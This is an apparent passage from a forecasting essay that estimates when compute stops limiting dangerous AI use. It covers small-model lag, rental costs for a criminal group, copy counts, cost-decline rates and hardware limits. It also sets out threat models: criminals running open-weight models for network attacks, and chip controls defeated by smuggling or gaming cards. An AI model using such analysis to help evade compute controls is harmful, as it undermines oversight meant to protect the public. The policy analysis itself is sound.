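Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. This fits the results from LM Arena, where users ask their own questions and the lag was longest. But small models were also improving faster there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

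Newer scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Among leading closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 in February 2025, and o3 had reached 147.3 that April. This puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, although the uncertainty range for its score (141 to 151) allows a much shorter lag.

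If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, one card can now run a model that does as well on benchmarks as the best models of December 2025 to June 2026. Those include Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the simulated attack The Last Ones. But Kimi K3, which has 70 times as many parameters as the card can hold, completed a simulated network attack only once in ten attempts. So a model on a single card probably can't pass the network test yet, even if it does well on benchmarks.

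For now, compute probably stops this person. They would need 49 cards, costing about $98,000, to hold Kimi K3, and even that model is unreliable.

### A small group renting chips

A group can rent hardware instead of buying it. Kimi K3 runs on 32 H100s, which rent for $4.76 an hour each, or about $152 an hour in total. The criminal group's $1 million would pay for about nine months. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and another rise of that size would cut this to about seven months.

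The group's main limit is the quality of the models it can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index from January to May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

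The true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and the lag measured on those tests is closer to 8 to 10 months. AI companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which the index therefore leaves out.

More chips would do little to shorten the lag, whether it is four months or ten. The group can already run the best models it can get, and it has to wait for someone to release or steal better ones.

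### Companies, states and AI labs

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that use this compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world total, but it says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with uses such as recommending videos.

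The five AI labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, so a government that watched only those labs would miss most of the compute. Cloud customers, smaller developers and companies running open-weight models use much of the rest.

A leading lab has enough compute for the network test and probably enough for the scientist test. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could do about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is nearly enough for the highest estimate from counting neurons, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The labs may lack the right software.

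A state with fewer chips can run fewer AIs and takes longer to train new ones. But Huawei's flagship data centre alone has about as much computing capacity as 3,000 of the 32-chip clusters that can run Kimi K3. A government with no data centre could buy the same gaming cards as the criminal group.

### How many copies could run at once

Some dangers depend on numbers. One AI scientist might design a virus, but replacing much of the world's workforce would take millions of copies. The most that could run at once is:

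Copies = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ FLOP/s per copy

Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were still waiting for installation. Epoch AI's best guess is that 16 million were running, which assumes three months between sale and use. If it took six months, the figure would be 12 million. Using 16 million:

16 million × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s

The table divides this by several estimates of what one copy needs and compares the results with a world population of 8.1 billion.

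| One copy | FLOP/s needed | Copies | People per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 writing 50 tokens per second, short text | 10^13 | 1.6 billion | 5 |
| The same with a text of a million tokens | 2.5 × 10^14 | 64 million | 130 |
| A human brain, at the level that is more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 16 million | 500 |
| A human brain, at the top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 160,000 | 50,000 |
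| A human brain, with a seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 8 | 1 billion |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every chip runs at peak speed and does nothing else. Unlike people, copies can work around the clock, so sixteen million of them put in as many hours as 67 million people with 40-hour weeks.

Compute is still a barrier to passing the humanity test if ability adds up brain by brain, as Stiefel and Coggan assume. Three times eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP/s, 1,500 times the combined capacity of all working chips.

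Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, made a similar calculation for a different purpose. He wanted to know how many AI systems might have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that would lead people to consider their welfare. He used three inputs:

1. **World compute.** He estimated that a year's production of AI chips in 2025 could do 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. He started from NVIDIA's reported sales of 3.5 million chips of its Blackwell generation, which he took to be about 60% of world output. This figure leaves out chips made in earlier years.
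2. **Need per copy.** He used 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, following Carlsmith. For a small AI model he used Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, it needs 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s.
3. **Share of compute.** He considered shares from 0.001% to 10%, since most chips will be idle or doing something else.

Together, the 2025 chips could run 13 million copies of a brain-sized model or 9.3 billion copies of Llama-2 7B, more than one per person. But Llama-2 7B is a small model from 2023 that couldn't pass any of the three tests for a dangerous AI.

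In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, world compute reaches 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. If 0.01% of that went to such systems, it would be enough to run 44 million copies of the small model or 62,000 brain-sized ones. He concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit and that the number of systems will depend more on what people want to use.

One of his other benchmarks contains an error. He lists 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the larger model, Llama-3 405B, but his own rule gives 2 × 405 billion × 100 = 8 × 10^13. Correcting the error raises the number of copies tenfold.

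Sharma based his estimate on electricity use instead of chip sales. He took the power that data centres used in 2024 and assumed that 5% to 30% of their computing was for AI and that each joule powered 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that this AI computing was equivalent to 100,000 to 10 million human brains, and that it would rise to the equivalent of 10 million to 100 million by 2030. Even the highest figure is little more than 1% of the world's population.

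However, data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. Sharma calculates that all the world's energy could support about 2 billion brains' worth of computing at 10^16 FLOP/s each. He therefore thinks the limit depends on how much energy people choose to use for computing.

### Can governments make compute a barrier?

Even where enough chips exist, governments could try to keep them from people who might misuse them. They have tried or considered several methods:

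- **Export controls.** Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules that it has changed several times.
- **Customer checks.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential for cyberattacks.
- **Limits on private clusters.** This is the approach of Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, with its cap of 16 H100-equivalents.

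The case for such measures is that AI chips are expensive, come from a few companies and are fairly easy to trace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the sales of five chip designers from earnings reports, company statements and press coverage. Inspectors with access to the sales records could make much more accurate estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips counted are equivalent to 15 million H100s and need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. A large fraction of them would be hard to hide because they would use so much power.

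Controls work best against someone who needs a lot of chips. A 10^26-FLOP training run that lasts 100 days takes about 12,000 H100s at peak speed, while running Kimi K3 takes 32. Suppose inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. The missing 20,000 would be enough for one such training run, if a single group gathered most of them in one place, or for 625 separate groups to run Kimi K3.

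Smugglers need to move only a few dozen chips to supply such a group. The *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2024 report by Baptista that China's military and government had acquired NVIDIA chips despite being targets of the American export ban. Customer checks would make renting harder, but the criminal group could buy gaming cards instead.

The treaty's limit has a similar weakness. It allows 16 H100-equivalents, or about 76 RTX 5090 cards, and Kimi K3 fits on 49 of those cards. The permitted hardware could also do 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 16 times the estimate of 10^15 for the human brain.

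Lowering the limit would help only if someone knew how low to go. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares the problem to storing uranium. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place, but nobody can do the same for computers. According to the post, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe, while the ten largest supercomputers could almost certainly run an extremely powerful AI. The safe limit is somewhere in between, but finding it would require a true minimum for R, which a brain estimate doesn't provide.

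Chips already sold are a further problem. Shiller estimates that a top AI chip lasts five to eight years, so a ban on new sales would take years to reduce the stock. In his most conservative scenario, chip makers never improve their chips or increase production, but the stock still grows to about 10^23 FLOP/s by 2033, six times what was running at the end of 2025, because new chips arrive faster than old ones wear out.

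Gaming cards would be even harder to recover. In early 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cited sales of 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to individuals. Byrnes thinks that if one such card can run a human-level AI, only extraordinary measures such as "totalitarian-level surveillance" could control the technology. As small models improve, the cards people already own can also do more.

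Governments can use chip controls to slow down training and limit how many copies of a model a hostile state can run. The controls are much less useful against a group that needs to run only one copy for a few days.

### Would larger AIs protect people from smaller ones?

Small AIs run by careless people might matter less if careful organisations had much larger ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about eight million times as much compute as a person with one gaming card. If that card could run a human-level AI, a company with OpenAI's compute could run something far more capable and might use it to stop the smaller AIs.

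Byrnes doubts that this would work, even if the large AIs were obedient. Their owners might be unable to coordinate, attack might be easier than defence, or the owners might not try. He gives the example of risky virus research, which a few institutions have tried and failed to stop, while others are making the problem worse.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust even a well-behaved AI to defend them. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international cooperation or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

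How much a larger AI helps depends on the task. In network security, defenders with the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get equally good open-weight ones. If open-weight models lag by four to ten months, defenders have that long to find and fix the flaws, though an attacker needs only one company that hasn't installed the fixes. A pandemic is harder to stop with computing. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions.

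Careful organisations may not get a head start either. Some people expect the first human-level AI to be so inefficient that it runs only on the largest computers, which would give the owners of those computers time to prepare. Byrnes replies that researchers do far more experiments in total on small clusters than on huge ones. A start-up or university group might find a much more efficient method and develop it on the hardware it already has, which inspectors would miss if they watched only the largest data centres.

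## Projecting how the answer changes with time

A task that is too expensive in December 2026 may be cheap by 2030. To estimate when a buyer will be able to afford it, divide what the task needs by what they can afford now. This gives the gap. Then work out how long a trend takes to close it:

Years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose the task costs 1,000 times what the buyer can afford, and that cost halves every year. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 2 is about 0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives a wait of about 10 years.

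Choosing the yearly factor is harder, because published rates run from about 1.25 to 75 and measure different things.

### Four trends

Chip performance per dollar improves slowly. In Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, performance grew 2.5-fold and hardware costs doubled each year, so performance per dollar grew 1.25-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) implies a somewhat faster rate. It reports that the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of compute. If this compares logarithms, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. A factor of 1.4 is a reasonable middle value.

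Performance per watt has improved at a similar rate. The power needs of the same supercomputers also doubled each year, so their performance per watt again grew by a factor of 1.25 a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so its performance per watt grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year.

Total installed compute grows much faster, because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed since a surge in 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total compute will eventually slow to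 the same rate. Growth in the total increases the number of copies of an AI the world can run, but it doesn't make a task cheaper for someone with a fixed budget.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year, in three steps:

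1. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability.
2. Among models trained in the same way, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average slope of 0.168.
3. Leading models improve by another 0.297 points a year that extra compute doesn't explain. Since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same ability.

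The rate of improvement is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold a year using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

The sixfold figure also covers only training. A method that lets a model learn from fewer examples reduces training compute, but if the finished model has as many active parameters as before, running it still takes as much arithmetic per token.

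### The falling price of a fixed result

The price of a given result is a better guide for someone who only wants to run a model. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

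That fall is unusually steep, equivalent to about 80-fold a year. The average was 13-fold a year, with games at 7- to 10-fold and mathematics at 16- to 19-fold. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

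One reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in price comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, since a subsidised price could rise again. Another expected the cost of finished, open-ended work to fall more slowly, because the buyer also pays for retries, checks and a person to approve the result. This second objection applies less to a criminal than to a bank, because a criminal can skip the approval.

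Studies that follow the whole market find slower price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares thousands of list prices with a measure of each model's ability. At constant ability, prices fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a yearly factor of about 1.67, but they didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts for features such as speed and finds a fall of 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4.

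Both studies found that companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Progress comes from new models that do more for a similar price, so a buyer who stays with an old model benefits little. Zhu found that half of the total fall in price came in two months, February and September 2025.

These results don't refute the 13-fold figure, because Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that reached a given score. An attacker who needs one result would look for that model too. But Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and nobody has measured such a long trend for attacks on networks. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but that test was weak because it applied one set of token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month.

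### From a gap to a date

The table applies each rate to a task that needs 1,000 times what the buyer can afford.

| What is getting cheaper | Yearly factor | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score that AI has only just reached | 75 | 1.6 |
| A benchmark score, on average | 13 | 2.7 |
| Training a model of a given ability, from better methods alone | 6 | 3.9 |
| A benchmark score that AI reached two years ago | 4.7 | 4.5 |
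| AI at list price, adjusted for ability and other features | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| AI at list price, adjusted for ability | 1.67 | 13.5 |
| The same computation on newer chips | 1.4 | about 20 |

The last row applies to a fixed program, such as a brain emulation that nobody knows how to simplify. For most other tasks its rate of change is too slow, because programmers keep finding ways to do the work with less computation.

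The task that needs a million times as much computing as a typical successful run on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, would cost $168 million, which is 168 times the criminal group's budget. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the group could afford the task in two years, in December 2028. If it fell 1.4-fold a year, the group would have to wait about 15 years, until early 2042, assuming its budget stayed at $1 million.

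Price trends apply only once an AI can do the task. No model has passed the scientist test, so there is no starting price to project from. If a model first passed it in 2029 at 1,000 times the price a buyer could afford, the average rate of decline would make it affordable in about 2032.

### Trends that contain one another

Multiplying all the rates together is a common mistake, because the 13-fold figure already includes cheaper chips and better methods. The product of 13, 6 and 1.4 is about 109-fold a year, which would close the 1,000-fold gap in 18 months instead of 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed this to competition, hardware and algorithms together. Dividing 13 by the hardware rate of 1.4 leaves about 9-fold a year for everything else.

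Trends that don't overlap can be multiplied. A developer with a fixed budget who wants to train a model of a given ability benefits from both cheaper chips and better training methods, so the yearly factor is 1.4 × 6, or 8.4. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap closes in 3.2 years. If the developer's budget also doubles every year, the factor is 16.8 and the gap closes in about 2.4 years.

Growth in total installed compute already includes the gains from better chips. In Epoch AI's supercomputer data, performance grew 2.5-fold because spending doubled and performance per dollar rose 1.25-fold. Multiplying the 2.5 by 1.25 again would count the improvement in chips twice.

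### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 calculations per second and expected a personal computer to match it by about 2030. Ten years later, in the essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he used his higher estimate of 10^14, scaled up from the retina, and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

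Moravec's prediction came true. The RTX 5090 gaming card, which went on sale in January 2025, has a peak speed of 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a list price of $1,999, or about 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000. This comparison slightly favors Moravec, because the speed is for 16-bit numbers and the price excludes the rest of the computer.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019, which was much too early. Adjusted for inflation, that $1,000 is roughly the price of one RTX 5090, which came out in 2025 and has about a hundredth of the speed he predicted. If the speed available at that price grew 1.4-fold a year, a card would reach his figure in about 2038.

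He thought that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that this growth would speed up, but it has recently grown by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.5 a year. His brain estimate was also probably too high. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second, which is far above the rate at which most neurons fire. At one spike per second, the same multiplication gives 10^14, which is Moravec's figure.

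A 200-fold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by about 16 years if costs fall 1.4-fold a year, but by only two years if they fall 13-fold. The accuracy of the brain estimate therefore matters more to a forecast like Kurzweil's than to one based on the price of AI.

The hardware alone didn't produce human-level AI. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, but nobody had a program that could use either machine to do what a brain does. Kurzweil had allowed for such a delay, since he didn't expect a computer to pass for human in conversation until 2029.

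Cheap hardware has let more people experiment. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in deep learning, on two gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI found that a single card can now run open-weight models that trail the best models by a year or less on several benchmarks.

But people don't train the leading models on such cards. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one RTX 5090 about 15,000 years at peak speed. Moravec was about right on when people would own a machine that matched his estimate of the brain's speed, but the programs that now run on such machines were trained in data centres.

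### How much faster chips can get

Chip makers have long made chips faster by shrinking transistors, the switches that chips use to compute, so that more fit on each one. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when these gains will end, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

The size of the transistors and the number of cores, the units that work in parallel, explained almost all of the progress in that period. The model assumes that transistors will stop shrinking at a limit between roughly 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and that each core needs some minimum number of them. It predicts that transistors will stop shrinking in about 2030 and that the number of cores will stop growing in about 2033. Progress would end between 2027 and 2035, when the best chips would do between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

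Those speeds are for single-precision (32-bit) numbers and leave out the special circuits that AI chips use to multiply tables of numbers. The RTX 5090 already does about 10^14 FLOP/s by that measure, which is the bottom of the predicted range. A Rubin GPU's 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't show that the limit has been broken, because that speed is for 16-bit numbers and uses the special circuits.

Epoch AI also converts the limit into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, but this appears to be an error. That is about how much computation a chip at the limit would do in three years, so it still has to be divided by the chip's price. For a $2,000 chip, this gives about 5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. The published figure would therefore understate the price of future computing by a factor of about 2,000.

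The model covers only flat chips made of conventional transistors, not chips with several layers of transistors or entirely different designs. Other estimates allow for more improvement. In one cited on the page, transistor density improves another 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacked chips succeed. Cotra expected the price of computation to level off about six orders of magnitude below its 2020 level, counting more specialised chips and cheaper manufacturing. If the price fell 1.4-fold a year, that drop would take about 41 years.

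Energy sets a separate limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy that conventional chips must spend on switching transistors, charging the wires between them and replacing current that leaks away. They estimated that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, though with a wide margin of error. This is far less than the Landauer limit would allow, because the estimate includes the energy that real transistors and wires need.

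If energy efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years. If the 16-bit arithmetic of an H100 improved by that much, 10^15 FLOP/s would take 3.5 watts instead of 700, less than a fifth of the power a brain uses.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether scaling is ending

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run on smaller hardware, thinks the useful limit is much closer. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, makes three main points:

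- Moving data costs more than calculating with it. Faster arithmetic doesn't help much if the chip spends its time and energy fetching numbers from memory.
- GPUs reached their best performance per dollar in about 2018. Later gains came from features that chip makers can add only once, such as support for numbers with fewer bits.
- AI companies therefore have only one or two years left in which building larger systems will bring worthwhile improvements.

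Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers leave most of their existing hardware's capacity unused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that leading training runs use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed and that running a model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they couldn't be used to judge what the newest clusters would produce.

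The low figure for running models supports Fu, who reads it as room for improvement. It also supports Dettmers's first point, since a chip with one user may spend most of its time waiting for data.

A year later, the evidence is mixed. Dettmers's claim about 2018 is too strong if all later features count, because Epoch AI's figure of 1.25-fold a year compounds to nearly a fourfold gain from 2019 to 2025. But he is right that some of those features can't be repeated. Chip makers have already cut the number of bits from 16 to 4, and they can't halve it many more times.

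Newer chips also improve unevenly. If an H100 from 2022 uses 1,400 watts with its cooling and other equipment, the Rubin GPU of 2026 does about 2.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt, a 1.2-fold improvement each year. Its memory bandwidth is 5.7 times as high, or about 3.2 times as high per watt. Engineers have been working on the problem that Dettmers identified, and they have made more progress on it than on arithmetic.

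Epoch AI measured the effect across the industry. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses this index and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

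These gains count against Dettmers's prediction of an early stop, at least for running models. They also confirm his point that FLOP/s leave out much of what matters. We can't tell from one year of data how long such gains will last.

Software has produced some of the improvement Fu expected. Speculative decoding, for example, made Kimi K3 about three times as fast on the same chips. But such gains are also finite, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Raising use from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price of a given benchmark score falls fivefold in under eight months.

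AI models kept improving in 2026, as OpenAI's results on Zero Energy show. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used, so it is hard to tell how much larger systems contributed. Most of Anthropic's models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so better methods probably contributed a great deal. Dettmers's two-year forecast about scaling runs until December 2027 and could still prove right. If it does, that still wouldn't settle how capable AI can become, because methods can improve even if hardware doesn't.

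### Electricity and money

Total compute can keep growing after chips stop improving, as long as companies can pay for more chips and find the power to run them.

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would use about 14 gigawatts at 700 watts each. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, electricity use grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, AI chips would need as much power by the end of 2032 as all the power stations in the United States can produce, about 1,200 gigawatts. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, unless the world builds power stations far faster than it does now.

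A slowdown would still leave a great deal of compute. A tenth of US generating capacity is 120 gigawatts, enough to power about 170 million H100-equivalents. If a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could do the work of 170 million brains. A shortage of electricity could therefore prevent AI from replacing most of the world's workers for some time, but it wouldn't stop one group from running one model.

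Money may run short first. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, up from $433 million in 2023, and that this was growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring annual spending to about $2.5 trillion, roughly 8% of US annual output. One company could spend that much only if its revenue or its funding from investors grew nearly as fast.

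The largest cloud companies have increased their spending more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that their capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. It also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

A chip shortage can reverse the trend for people who rent chips, as happened in early 2026 when rental prices rose 30%. A projection based only on chip performance would not have predicted that increase. Over several years, though, an increase of that size matters little, because a 13-fold yearly decline offsets it in about five weeks.

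### If hardware stopped improving

If chips stopped getting faster, cheaper or more efficient after December 2026, the cost of a successful run on Zero Energy would stay at about $168 instead of falling further, because the same model would do the same work on the same kind of chip.

A war that closed chip factories could also raise prices, and most of the remaining chips would wear out within five to eight years. OpenAI could withdraw the model, but it couldn't withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. By October 2026, open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

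Companies could also make attacks harder by fixing the flaws that today's models exploit. A successful attack might then need a better model or many more attempts. This is a more promising way to restore a barrier than waiting for chips to reach their limits. But each task needs its own defenses, and securing a network wouldn't stop someone from designing a biological virus.

Better methods would keep lowering costs on the same chips. Progress would probably slow, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and would no longer get more of it for the same money. Even if costs only halved each year, the criminal group could afford the $168 million task in a little over seven years.

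The limits matter most for tasks that remain far out of reach. If a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, passing the humanity test would take about 1,200 times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about eight years. If energy efficiency improved 1.3-fold a year, chips would be about eight times as efficient by then, but a machine able to pass the test would still need about 2 terawatts, nearly twice what all US power stations can produce. If efficiency stopped improving now, it would need 17 terawatts.
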